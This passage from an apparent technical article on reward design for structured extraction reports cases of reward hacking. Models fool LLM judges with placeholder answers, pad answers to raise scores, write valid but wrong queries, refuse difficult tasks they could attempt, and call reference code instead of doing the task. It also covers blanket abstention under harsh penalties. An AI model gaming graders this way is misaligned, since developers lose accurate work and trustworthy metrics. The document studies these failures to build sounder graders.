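| Master-RM (7B, trained to resist these responses) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

As a judge, Claude did worst with a single space, which it accepted as the answer to 57.7 percent of problems from the MATH benchmark. A single space is also a placeholder value that satisfies a `minLength` of 1. The questions covered mathematics and general knowledge rather than extraction, and newer judges may do better. But these judges were given the correct answers, which a label-free judge doesn't have.

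A model can learn to exploit this weakness on its own during training. Zhao and colleagues first noticed it when a model they were training with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge stopped solving problems and began to answer with phrases like "Solution", which the judge kept rewarding.

To fix this, they trained a better judge by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 graded answers and 20,000 opening sentences from other answers, which they marked as wrong. The resulting model, Master-RM, agrees with human graders about as well as GPT-4o does. Most of the improvement came from training on the graded answers. Training the same model without the extra 20,000 examples produced Multi-sub RM and cut the average error from 12.6 to 1.1 percent. A developer could make similar examples for invoices by blanking fields or swapping values in otherwise good records.

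Changes to the prompt were less dependable. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five votes lowered the average error for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9 percent but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B to 40.4 percent. Removing the question from the prompt cut the larger model's error from 87.6 percent to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent on general questions. An extraction judge can't drop the source document, because it has nothing else to compare the value with.

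A model can also raise its score from a judge by padding its answers. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* describes training o4-mini on 100 medical cases that each required a one-phrase answer. GPT-4.1 compared the answers with references and added together 0.15 for an exact match, 0.35 for a synonym, 0.35 for the same disease family and 0.15 for a partial overlap, where each applied. The model learned to add synonyms, doses and entire treatment plans. Scores rose by as much as 20 to 30 points with no gain in clinical accuracy, probably because a longer answer had more chances to earn each award.

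OpenAI rewrote the judge's prompt to make it place each answer on one of six levels of clinical closeness, and added worked examples. Accuracy rose by about 5 points after training with the new grader, but the same grader measured the gain, and some padding remained. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that weaker judges may accept long but wrong answers. Schemas reduce this problem because a number or a short string leaves little room for padding.

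A judge that is too strict can also do harm. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer questions from memory or abstain. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the trained model then refused 98 percent of new questions about such capitals. The model could still produce the answers, and got 94 percent right when they blocked it from writing "I don't know". If a judge regularly rejected correct invoice numbers like 4471/A, an extractor might learn to leave the field blank for the same reason.

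Yue and Vance also tried training without a judge. They rewarded the answer that most of the untrained model's own samples agreed on. This earned as much reward as training on the answer key and didn't cause the refusals. *SCRIBES* does something similar for web pages, using a language model's own extractions as stand-in labels. Both methods pass on any mistake that the first model makes consistently, so if most of its samples leave `vendor` blank, a blank is graded as correct.

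### A combined grader for the invoice

The checks do better together, because an output that slips past one often fails another. The following grader needs the text of the invoice in each training row, under `source`, but no reference values:

```python
import json, re, jsonschema
from datetime import date

SIGNS = {"GBP": "£", "EUR": "€", "USD": "$"}

def field_checks(inv, source):
    text = source.lower()
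    words = re.findall(r"[\w/-]+", text)
    printed = {float(a.replace(",", ""))
               for a in re.findall(r"[£€$]([\d,]+\.\d\d)", source)}
    vendor = inv["vendor"].strip().lower()
    day = date.fromisoformat(inv["invoice_date"])
    adds_up = (inv["total"] > 0 and
               abs(inv["subtotal"] + inv["tax"] - inv["total"]) < 0.005)
    order = inv["purchase_order"]
    return [
        3 <= len(vendor) <= 40 and vendor in text,
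        inv["invoice_number"].lower() in words,
        f"{day.day} {day:%B %Y}" in source,
        adds_up and inv["subtotal"] in printed,
        adds_up and inv["tax"] in printed,
        adds_up and inv["total"] in printed,
        SIGNS[inv["currency"]] in source,
        order is None or order.lower() in words,
    ]

def grade(sample, item):
    inv = json.loads(sample["output_text"])
    jsonschema.validate(inv, SCHEMA,
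                        format_checker=jsonschema.FormatChecker())
    checks = field_checks(inv, item["source"])
    return sum(checks) / len(checks)
```

An invalid record raises an error and so scores zero. A valid record's score is the share of its eight fields that pass. The correct record scores 1. The table shows the results for the three faulty records and for a fourth whose fields contain text and numbers from the wrong parts of the invoice.

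| Field | Placeholders | Copied input | Plausible filler | Misplaced values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vendor | Fails (blank) | Fails (too long) | Fails (not on invoice) | "Subtotal" passes |
| invoice_number | Fails (blank) | Fails (blank) | Fails (not on invoice) | "2026" passes |
| invoice_date | Fails (not on invoice) | Fails (not on invoice) | Fails (not on invoice) | 2026-03-03 passes |
| subtotal | Fails (total is zero) | Fails (total is zero) | Fails (not on invoice) | 82 passes |
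| tax | Fails (total is zero) | Fails (total is zero) | Fails (not on invoice) | 410 passes |
| total | Fails (total is zero) | Fails (total is zero) | Fails (not on invoice) | 492 passes |
| currency | GBP passes | GBP passes | GBP passes | GBP passes |
| purchase_order | `null` passes | `null` passes | `null` passes | `null` passes |
| **Score** | **0.25** | **0.25** | **0.25** | **1.0** |

The first three records get the same scores as they did with reference values, without any labelling. The reward now depends on the invoice, so no fixed record can get full marks across the dataset.

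The fourth record gets a perfect score even though four of its fields are wrong. A model is unlikely to return "Subtotal" as a company name, but on real invoices it could more easily make similar mistakes, such as giving the customer's name instead of the supplier's or the due date instead of the invoice date. The grader also accepts `null` for the purchase order even when the invoice has one. It expects dates in the form "3 March 2026" and amounts in pounds with two decimal places, so a correct answer for an invoice dated 03/03/26 would lose a mark.

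A judge can assess the values that pass the code's checks. If a field counts only when both the code and the judge approve it, the code can reject blanks and stray punctuation before they reach the judge, which removes many of the responses that fooled the judges in Zhao and colleagues' tests. If the judge is right about 91 percent of the remaining values, the rate in *EG-GRPO*, and its mistakes are random, the correct record averages 0.91, the misplaced one 0.50 and the placeholder record 0.23, so training still favours reading the invoice properly.

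Consistent mistakes are more dangerous than that average suggests. A judge with the same overall accuracy might accept the customer's name as the vendor every time both names appear. The wrong name would earn full marks on all those invoices, and the developer would see only a high and steady reward.

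## Whether a schema-only reward does harm or merely teaches nothing

A model can stop extracting real values from invoices and still earn a high, steady reward from a schema-only grader. People disagree about whether training on such a grader would cause this. Supporters of a structural reward expect the model to learn the format and otherwise stay the same, while critics expect it to learn that blanks and defaults are safer than real values. If the output is already valid every time, neither side has a reason to expect the schema score to change anything.

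Suppose a model returns a valid record for 92 percent of invoices and reads 80 percent of fields correctly, whether or not the record is valid. The accounts system can use only valid records, so it receives correct values for about 74 percent of all fields. The table shows what training might lead to, assuming a blank record gets a quarter of its fields right by luck, as the Harlow Paper record did.

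| Outcome | Valid records (the reward) | Fields read correctly | Correct fields the system can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 92% | 80% | 74% |
| Better structure, same reading | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Decay, with half the records blank | 100% | 52.5% | 52.5% |

Better structure is useful even if the model reads its input no better than before. But the reward is perfect in each of the last two rows, so a developer has to measure the accuracy of the values to tell the two rows apart. The drift calculated earlier would move the model towards the last row.

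### The gap between validity and accuracy

Valid output often contains wrong values. Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026), in *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, released 93,695 extraction tasks recorded from users of ScrapeGraphAI, an open-source library for pulling data out of web pages. They also tested four models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on 2,714 tasks:

| Model | Valid JSON | Schema-valid | Value score (0 to 1) |
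|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 95.4% | 79.5% | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 4B | 96.8% | 83.0% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 30B | 99.1% | 93.6% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, fine-tuned | 95.6% | 91.7% | 0.46 |

The value score measures agreement with reference answers from another model, GPT-5-nano. Those answers can be wrong, so the score is not the share of values that are correct. The fine-tuned model had an advantage because it had trained on GPT-5-nano's answers.

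For text fields, the score uses BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts matching runs of words, usually up to four words long. "Harlow Paper Ltd" is too short to contain a four-word run, so some BLEU software gives even a perfect copy less than full marks. Brach and colleagues warn that BLEU can be too generous or too harsh on short strings.

To measure correctness more directly, three of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-5-nano's records, all schema-valid, against the web pages. They edited 77 of the records and changed 272 of the 858 values, or 31.7 percent. Some of those changes replaced a paraphrase with the page's exact wording, so the share of factual errors is probably lower.

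They then scored other models against the corrected records:

| Model | Schema-valid | Value score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 100% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, fine-tuned | 90% | 0.45 |

The ranking is unreliable because the corrected records began as GPT-5-nano's drafts and the scores still use BLEU. But even the strongest models here produce values that are far from perfect, despite near-perfect validity.

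*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 open models on 995 synthetic emails, such as support tickets and sick-leave requests. Each email contained every value the schema required. In one setting, the prompt included the schema and an example, and in another, the software also enforced the schema during generation.

| Total across the 22 models | Schema in prompt | Schema also enforced |
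|---|---|---|
| Failed outputs | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing keys or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong values or extra keys | 14,171 | 20,652 |
| Fully correct records | 7,791 | 7,646 |

Part of the rise in wrong values comes from how errors are counted, because an output that doesn't parse has no values to mark wrong. But enforcement also made some good records worse. DeepSeek-R1 14B had only one failed output without enforcement, yet with it the number of fully correct records fell from 433 to 364.

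Gaps like these show what a schema check misses, but they don't show how training on that check changes a model. Tenckhoff and colleagues changed only the prompt and the decoder, not the models' weights. A model that gets a third of its values wrong before schema-only training might get the same third wrong afterwards. Benchmarks that an empty answer can pass also show that a grader is weak, but they don't involve training a model on it.

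### Models that exploited format checks in training

Shopify used GRPO to train Sidekick, its assistant for online merchants. One of Sidekick's jobs is to turn a merchant's request into a query that selects a group of customers. Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems*, a post based on a July 2025 conference talk by McNamara, Lafferty and Garner, describes a reward that combined syntax and schema checks with LLM judges.

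When a merchant asked for customers with the status "enabled", the correct filter was `customer_account_status = 'ENABLED'`, but the model learned to write `customer_tags CONTAINS 'enabled'`. Tags are free-text labels that merchants attach to customers, so a tag filter accepts any word. The query is valid, but it finds only customers tagged "enabled". The model also learned to explain why it couldn't help with difficult tasks instead of attempting them, and it invented IDs and used wrong enum values.

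Shopify updated its validators and judges to recognise these failures. Syntax validation accuracy then rose from about 93 to 99 percent, and the judges' average correlation, presumably with human ratings, rose from 0.66 to 0.75. Whole conversations were as good as those from a model trained by supervised fine-tuning.

The tag filter resembles the copied-input record, because in both cases a permissive text field lets the model avoid a stricter one. Shopify's reward, however, included judges meant to assess meaning as well as a schema check, and the model got past both. A schema check alone would also have accepted the tag filter, which makes harm from a schema-only reward more plausible. The post does not say how often the model used tag filters before or after training, so it does not show how strong the effect was.

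Valid but useless queries can also arise without any reward. In a later post, Shopify describes a model that it had fine-tuned, with supervised learning, only on successful queries. When a merchant asked for customers who were doctors, which Shopify has no data on, the model wrote a query that returned nobody. The merchant could easily conclude that none of the customers were doctors, and the problem did not show up in Shopify's training metrics. A developer who finds empty results after reinforcement learning therefore needs to check whether the model produced them before that training.

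The clearest measured loss of content comes from instruction following. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained Tülu 3 8B, an open chat model, on requests with checkable conditions, such as a minimum length or a list of words to include. In the first version, the reward depended only on whether the response met the conditions. The second version added a score for general quality from a reward model.

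| Test | Before | Conditions only | Conditions and reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (types of condition seen in training) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench (new types of condition) | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 84.3 | 83.2 | not reported |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 | not reported |

One request contained a maths problem about flower prices and required an answer of at least 972 words, including "interview" five times and several other keywords. Pyatkin and colleagues print an answer consisting of the required words, repeated in bold. They also used GPT-4.1 to rate responses against the requests with such conditions removed, and the responses from before training scored higher.

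Here, content got worse as the reward rose. The fall on AlpacaEval is the most worrying result because its requests don't include these conditions, so the damage extended to ordinary use. The small changes on GSM8K and MMLU suggest that the model kept most of its knowledge and skill but used them less often to answer requests.

The effect may be weaker in extraction. Some of the conditions conflict with the request, such as one that each word of a summary start with the next letter of the alphabet. Filling in a sensible invoice schema doesn't conflict with reading the invoice, so only the risk of format errors would push a model to stop reading, and that risk may be small.

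The reward model recovered most of the loss, but the combined formula can still score a response that ignores the question above a good answer that breaks a condition. A response that meets its conditions gains 1 if the reward model scores it above 7, and loses 0.5 otherwise. With a single condition worth 1, a good response that meets the condition gets 2, one that meets it but ignores the question gets 0.5, and a good answer that breaks it gets 0. In the same way, a placeholder record can outscore a flawed extraction when the schema has too much weight.

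Other training reports give less detail. *What Broke & Why* describes a model that earned points for format while failing the problems, and recommends rewarding format only when the answer is right. *Chart-RVR* (2025), which trains models to reason about charts, reports that reward hacking can make training collapse early onto a behaviour that still earns full reward, and that training does not recover afterwards. It gives zero reward to responses with more than five line breaks in a row. That rule suggests the model had been padding its reasoning with blank lines to reach a length target, much as an extractor might pad a field to satisfy `minLength`.

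*SpecRL* (2026) guards against the same problem in formal specifications, statements about a program that software can verify. It gives zero reward to trivial specifications such as `ensures true`, which holds for any program, because they could otherwise score higher than a serious attempt that fails verification. Both this precaution and the predicted drift towards blank records are based on reasoning about the reward.

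*Kevin* (2025), which trains models to write fast code for graphics processors, offers a clue about when to expect harm. A 7-billion-parameter model often cheated by calling the reference code it was supposed to replace. According to the paper, the model could seldom do the real task, so cheating responses were probably the only ones that earned a reward. Switching to a 32-billion-parameter model did not entirely stop the cheating.

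The same could happen with a complicated schema, where a placeholder record might be the only response in its group to pass. The small models that could benefit most from a reward for structure would then also be the most vulnerable to its side effects.

### Format training without visible decay

Results from mathematics fit the milder predictions better. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) compares a reward for correct answers with one for format alone. The two models improved about equally for the first 15 steps. The format-only model then gained almost nothing more by step 100, but its score did not collapse. The paper attributes the plateau to the reward, which gave the model no way to improve the content within the correct format.

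A hundred steps may be too few to rule out a later decline, since the format-trained model in *Spurious Rewards* got worse between steps 150 and 300.

The closest results for structured output are inconclusive. Hu and Wu found that a purely structural signal slightly improved content. But both the preferred and the rejected examples came from a model they had already tuned on complete recipes, so blank records were probably too rare for training to reinforce. Lu and colleagues got mixed results on function calling, and Agarwal and colleagues did not test a structural reward by itself.

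A limited literature search found no controlled run in which a schema-only reward for extraction moved a model towards empty lists, constants or defaults, and none that tested for this shift and ruled it out. Companies may have run such tests without publishing them. For now, the claim that a schema-only reward damages extraction rests on how the reward is calculated and on similar failures in other tasks.

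### An experiment that would decide it

A direct test would be to train four copies of one model on the same documents, varying only the grader and the decoder. A schema-only grader would score two copies, and a grader that compares each field with a reference value would score the other two. One copy in each pair would use constrained decoding.

The schema-only copy without constrained decoding matters most. Critics predict that its blank rate will rise and its field accuracy will fall as the reward improves, while supporters expect it to produce more valid records and extract information from the documents as well as before.

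The copy of the model trained with the schema-only reward and constrained decoding should barely change. If it does, the cause is probably something other than the schema rules, such as a token limit.

The other two copies show how much the model could have learned from the same documents. They also help detect faults in the training set-up. If all four copies get worse, the learning rate may be too high, and the schema-only grader is probably not the cause.

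The researchers would measure field accuracy and blank rate on documents kept out of training, perhaps every 25 steps. Several details affect whether those measurements are reliable:

- **Type errors.** The accuracy score should accept "£492.00" as a correct reading of the total and record the type error separately. Otherwise, learning to write 492 would look like an improvement in reading.
- **Blanks.** The count needs to include every form of blank, but only where the document contains the answer. In the data from Brach and colleagues, the original records marked missing values as "NA", while GPT-5-nano used `null` or empty values. That difference alone accounted for 22.5 percent of the values that changed between the two sets.
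- **Invented values.** A model could replace blanks with "Acme Corp", which a blank count would miss. The researchers could also count how often the same vendor, number or date appears in records for unrelated documents.
- **Sample size.** With 500 test invoices of eight fields each and accuracy near 80 percent, the margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points if errors are independent. It could reach 3.5 points if the model tends to get a whole invoice right or wrong. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show how much the results vary between runs.

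The result also depends on the starting model. Finding no drift in a model that never writes blank records, or whose full extractions never fail, would be weak evidence about the models for which critics predict harm. Researchers should therefore measure, before training, how often the model writes blank records and how often its blank and full records pass the schema check.

They could then repeat the experiment with an easy schema and a difficult one. Blanks should spread faster under the difficult one. If they spread at the same rate under both, the explanation based on pass rates would be wrong or incomplete, even if the schema-only reward had done harm.

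The runs should continue for several hundred steps after the reward levels off, because a decline could follow the plateau. A small team could manage the basic set-up. The invoice tutorial from Daily Dose of DS already trains on a schema-only reward, so the team would mainly need to add more runs and a labelled set of test documents.

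## How to score blank fields

A grader that checks values still needs a rule for scoring blanks. The Harlow Paper invoice has no purchase order number, so `null` is the right answer for that field. On an invoice that prints one, `null` is a missed value, and a model could use it to avoid a difficult field. A model learns to leave fields empty if blanks get too much credit, and it learns to guess if blanks get no credit and errors have no penalty.

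### Four outcomes for one field

| | Model fills the field | Model leaves it blank |
|---|---|---|
| **Document states a value** | Extracted | Missed |
| **Document states no value** | Invented | Correctly blank |

A model can also fill in the wrong value when the document states the correct one, such as returning 429 for a total of 492. This counts as two errors, because the record contains a false total and lacks the true one.

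### How empty and overfilled records score

Suppose a form has 40 fields and a document gives values for only eight. In the table, field accuracy is the share of all 40 fields that match the reference, counting `null` against `null` as a match. Recall covers only the eight stated values, and precision covers only the fields the model filled.

| Record | Field accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
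| All 40 blank | 0.80 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Six right, the rest blank | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Eight right, ten invented | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Eight right, 32 invented | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The empty record scores higher on field accuracy than a record with all eight values correct and ten others invented. Training on that score would favour the model's least useful output.

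Grading code can accidentally give credit for missing fields. The field-match function in *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* looks up each field with Python's `get`, which returns `None` when the key is missing. If the reference value is also `None`, the two match, so even the empty object `{}` earns credit for every such field.

If the grader skips every field whose reference is `null`, the score is the same as recall and the empty record gets zero. However, the grader then does not check values invented for those fields, so the last record in the table gets full marks despite containing 32 of them.

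Measuring both precision and recall shows when a model invents values and when it leaves blank a field that the document could fill. F1 needs a special rule for documents that contain none of the requested values, because recall is then zero divided by zero. A sensible rule is to give 1 if the model left every field blank and 0 if it invented any value.

Totals across all fields can still hide a problem in one of them. Suppose only 20 of 100 invoices contain a purchase order number, while all 100 contain the other seven fields. A model that extracts those seven perfectly but always returns `null` for the purchase order gets 700 of the 720 values present right. Its overall recall is 97 percent, but its recall on `purchase_order` is zero. Developers therefore need precision and recall for each field.

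### When a guess pays

Precision and recall describe a whole set of records, whereas a training reward has to score one response at a time. A common scheme gives 1 point for a right value, 0 for a blank and −*k* for a wrong or invented value. If the model's best candidate has a probability *p* of being right, filling the field earns on average

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

This is more than the 0 points for a blank only if

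*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

With *k* = 0, any guess that has a chance of being right has a higher expected score than a blank. With *k* = 1, this is true only when confidence is above 50 percent, and with *k* = 3, only above 75 percent.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use this rule in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), as part of a broader argument about why language models state falsehoods with confidence. Most benchmarks give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that admits uncertainty. They propose penalising errors, as India's JEE entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT have done, and stating the penalty in the question. The penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the confidence threshold. For *t* = 0.75, the formula gives a penalty of 3, but their preprint gives 2, which corresponds to a threshold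 of 67 percent.

The penalty can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a blog post on the same research, gives results for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and declined the other 52 percent. The older o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. Applying the scoring rule to those percentages gives:

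| Penalty *k* | Guess pays above | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Never answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.04 | −0.51 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.56 | −2.01 | 0 |

A penalty of just 0.05 would put GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead. But with a penalty of 1, a model that never answered anything would beat both.

The claim that plain accuracy favours guessing rests on the assumption that a blank is never right, but in extraction the reference value is sometimes `null`. Suppose an invoice contains "Ref 88213", and there is a 40 percent chance that this is the purchase order number, a 10 percent chance that the real number is elsewhere and a 50 percent chance that the invoice has none. Under field accuracy, filling the field earns 0.4 on average and leaving it blank earns 0.5. If the grader skips `null` references, guessing scores higher. Under the penalty scheme,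 the guess earns 0.4 − 0.6*k*, which is positive only if *k* is below about 0.67.

A penalty does little to stop guesses based on how common a value is. If nine out of ten invoices are in sterling, a model that writes GBP without reading them still gains on average until the penalty *k* reaches 9.

### Choosing and applying a penalty

The penalty should reflect how much harm an error does. If a correct purchase order number saves a clerk one minute and a wrong one takes nine minutes to find and fix, then *k* = 9 and the model should fill the field only when it is more than 90 percent confident. Each field can have its own *k*, since a wrong word in a free-text description might justify a much lower penalty.

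The scheme takes a few lines of code, using the same `matches` function as the earlier grader:

```python
BLANKS = {"", "-", "n/a", "na", "none", "unknown"}

def points(field, value, reference, k):
    if value is None or str(value).strip().lower() in BLANKS:
        return 0.0
    if reference is not None and matches(field, value, reference):
        return 1.0
    return -k
```

The list of blanks stops a model from losing points for writing "N/A" instead of `null`. It doesn't include the number 0, which can be a genuine amount. With *k* = 1 for every field, the Harlow Paper records score as follows, along with an all-null record under a schema that permits one:

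| Record | Share of fields matching | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.000 | 7 |
| All null | 0.125 | 0 |
| Placeholders | 0.250 | −3 |
| Copied input | 0.250 | −4 |
| Plausible filler | 0.250 | −5 |

Scoring by the share of matching fields ranks the Acme Corp record above the honest blank, while scoring by points ranks it below. The correct record gets 7 points because a correct blank earns nothing.

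A developer might want to reward correct blanks too. On the 40-field form, a reward of 0.1 for each would give the empty record 3.2 points out of a possible 11.2, or 29 percent. A reward of 1 would raise its share back to 80 percent. Even without a reward for blanks, an invented value lowers a response's score relative to responses in its group that left the field blank, so training can still discourage invention.

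Stating the penalty in the prompt can also help. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models on 4,326 SimpleQA questions in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the revised version of their paper, published in *Nature*. With an error penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the prompt didn't mention the scoring and 0.18 when it did. Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models would have scored higher by declining every question.

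In the same experiment, the model also answered twice and declined if its answers disagreed. With a stated penalty of 1, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. An invoice system could likewise extract each record twice and blank the fields that differ, although this wouldn't catch a mistake that the model makes both times.

### Schemas that allow "not stated"

The simplest way to let a model leave a field blank is to make the field nullable, like `purchase_order` in the invoice schema. But `null` doesn't tell the accounts team whether the invoice lacks an order number or a stain covers it. A status key can separate the two:

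```python
"purchase_order": {"anyOf": [
    {"type": "object",
     "properties": {"status": {"const": "found"},
                    "value": {"type": "string", "minLength": 1}},
     "required": ["status", "value"]},
    {"type": "object",
     "properties": {"status": {"enum": ["not_stated", "unreadable"]},
                    "value": {"type": "null"}},
     "required": ["status", "value"]},
]}
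```

The `anyOf` keyword accepts either form but rejects a contradictory mix of the two, such as "not_stated" next to an order number. A developer can also add a reason code for blanks, such as "page_missing" or "stained".

Any way of marking a field blank can become an easy answer under a schema-only reward. A value-level grader that scores the status and the value separately can also reward made-up values. Every invoice names a vendor, so a record with the status "found" and the value "Acme Corp" would earn half marks for that field even when the vendor is wrong. The grader should give credit only when both parts are right.

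Reason codes are harder to grade because reference data rarely record why a field is empty. If the grader ignores the code, a model can write "stained" for any difficult field. One remedy is to create examples with known answers by deleting the order number from some invoices and blurring it on others.

OpenAI's security-policy example uses the status "needs review" for missing information. Two of the six sample questions have this reference label because the policy doesn't address them. The reference explanations name what is missing, such as encryption of data in transit. This makes the status easier to check than a bare "not stated", since a reviewer can search the policy for that topic.

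Without reference values, a grader can check the source text for signs that a blank is wrong. For example, if the text contains "PO number" or "purchase order", the code can reject `null` or send the field to a judge. Sending it to a judge is safer, because automatic rejection would also reject a correct `null` when the text contains "no purchase order required".

Adding an escape option doesn't ensure that a model will use it well. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on trivia questions, with prompts that stated the reward for abstaining. At a threshold of 75 percent, the models abstained on 20 percent of questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

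By abstaining, the models gave up many correct answers. With a threshold of 50 percent, the final version of OLMo 3 abstained on 483 of 500 questions, although it got 32 percent right when it had to answer. The models that Usman tested with constrained decoding never chose "insufficient evidence" for sentiment. Together, the two experiments show that models can choose an option to abstain almost always or never, but they differ in models, tasks and wording, so neither predicts how an invoice extractor will behave.

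Other evidence suggests that larger models respond more to stated thresholds. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B abstained more as the instructed threshold rose, though it gave its own confidence too little weight. With no stated threshold, it tended to abstain only below about 39 percent confidence. That policy would be best if a wrong answer lost about 0.63 points, which is a low penalty for getting an order number wrong.

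### Disguised missing data

People also invent values when a form requires them. Someone who doesn't want to give a birthday may enter 1 January, and a clerk without an order number may type 0000. The database then stores the made-up value as if it were real. In 2006, Ronald Pearson called this problem disguised missing data. The Pima Indians diabetes dataset, for example, lists a blood pressure of zero for some patients.

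People enter default values in required form fields for reasons similar to a model's. The form rejects a blank, has no code for "unknown" and accepts any value of the right type. The person filling it in often gains nothing from being accurate.

Some disguised values are impossible, like a blood pressure of zero. Others are dates or numbers that appear far more often than their neighbours. In 2007, Ming Hua and Jian Pei proposed a subtler test, which assumes that records with a disguised value often look like a random sample of the whole table. Invoices from a real supplier tend to share a currency and a range of prices. If "Acme Corp" is a filler, its records will probably have the same mix of currencies and prices as the full dataset. The test can fail when missing values cluster, for example because one supplier's invoices scan badly.

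These signs help identify placeholders in a model's output, but a developer should look for them in the reference values first. If clerks typed 0000 whenever an order number was missing, a grader that compares outputs with their records will reward 0000 and penalise a correct `null`. Converting those entries to `null` before training removes the problem.

Zeros need more care because 0 can be the correct answer. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* includes four sample press releases, and four of their eight reference counts of people killed or captured are 0. A model that always answered 0 would get half of these counts right. A release that reports that nobody was killed and one that doesn't mention deaths could both be labeled 0. Allowing `null` for the second case would distinguish them.

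### When the penalty is too high

*Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* advises penalising invented values more than missing ones if they do more harm, but doesn't suggest amounts or report a training run. If the penalty for invented values is too high, a model may learn to leave everything blank.

Suppose *k* = 9 and a model gets 85 percent of fields right but can't tell which ones are wrong. Filling a field earns 0.85 − 9 × 0.15 = −0.5 on average, so an empty record scores higher than a typical extraction. Training then makes blanks more common. Once every response in a group is blank, they all get the same score, so the scores can't move the model back toward filling fields. Moon cites a case from Che and colleagues (2026) in which reinforcement learning with an option to abstain produced a model that always abstained.

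Jain, Singhvi and colleagues (2025) report a milder version in *A Mathematical Framework for Custom Reward Functions in Job Application Evaluation*. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with GRPO to select or reject job applicants and return the decision as JSON. Early versions of the reward, which had harsher penalties, made the model "pessimistic". The paper gives no figures for those runs, and rejecting an applicant is only loosely comparable to leaving a field blank.

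The decision part of Jain and colleagues' final reward gives +2 for selecting a qualified applicant, −1 for selecting an unqualified one, −2 for rejecting a qualified one and 0 for rejecting an unqualified one. By itself, this favours selecting anyone with more than a 20 percent chance of being qualified. Yet the published results imply that the final model still rejected nine of 61 qualified applicants, as many as before reinforcement learning. It stopped selecting the two unqualified applicants that the earlier model had accepted. Jain and colleagues also used a low learning rate, a short training run and a KL penalty, so it isn't clear how much the softer penalties helped.

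A developer can reduce the risk of collapse by starting with a small penalty and raising it as accuracy improves. A grader with reference values can also penalize missed values. With *k* = 3 and a penalty of 1 for each missed value, the threshold for filling a field that certainly has a value falls from 75 to 50 percent. Correct blanks on absent fields still receive no penalty.

Training a model to abstain can also make its behaviour fragile. Moon trained OLMo 3 on examples that showed when to answer at thresholds of 50 and 90 percent. At 75 percent, which the training had not covered, the model answered only 1 percent of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt raised this to at least 93 percent. The experiment used supervised training on trivia, but it suggests that a developer who edits an extractor's prompt after training should measure again how often it leaves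 fields blank and how often it invents values.

The alternative is to let the model fill every field and have separate software remove doubtful values. Moon tried this by asking the model whether its own answer was correct and using labelled examples to convert the result to a probability. At a threshold of 75 percent, the method scored worse than always abstaining when it had 100 labelled questions, and slightly better when it had 200. It also scored worse than always abstaining when the labels came from one trivia dataset and the questions from another. A company using this method for invoices would therefore need labelled examples from its own documents.

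## How to test whether a grader measures content

Even a grader that compares values and penalises guesses can give full marks to an empty output because of one faulty line of code. Developers can look for such faults before training by grading outputs they know are bad. People disagree about how much testing is enough. A few checks take little time, but a model makes thousands of attempts during training and may find a shortcut that the checks didn't cover.

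### Two graders that rewarded doing nothing

FieldWorkArena is a benchmark from Fujitsu that tests AI agents on tasks in factories, warehouses and shops, such as spotting safety hazards. Wang, Li and colleagues at UC Berkeley (2026) describe its validator in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* The validator checks that the last message in the conversation came from the agent, then returns a score of 1.0. It never compares the message with an answer, so an agent could send `{}` and pass.

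It is unclear whether Fujitsu has fixed this. Fujitsu announced a new evaluation script in April 2026, but the announcement doesn't mention the validator.

The other example is tau-bench, which tests agents on customer service tasks for an airline and a retailer. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and on these the grader passes the agent if the database stays unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that does nothing therefore passes 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35 percent of the airline tasks.

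In mid-2025, the grader for another 2 percent of tau-bench's airline tasks and 3.6 percent of its retail tasks only checked whether the reply contained certain database text, so an agent could pass by printing the whole database.

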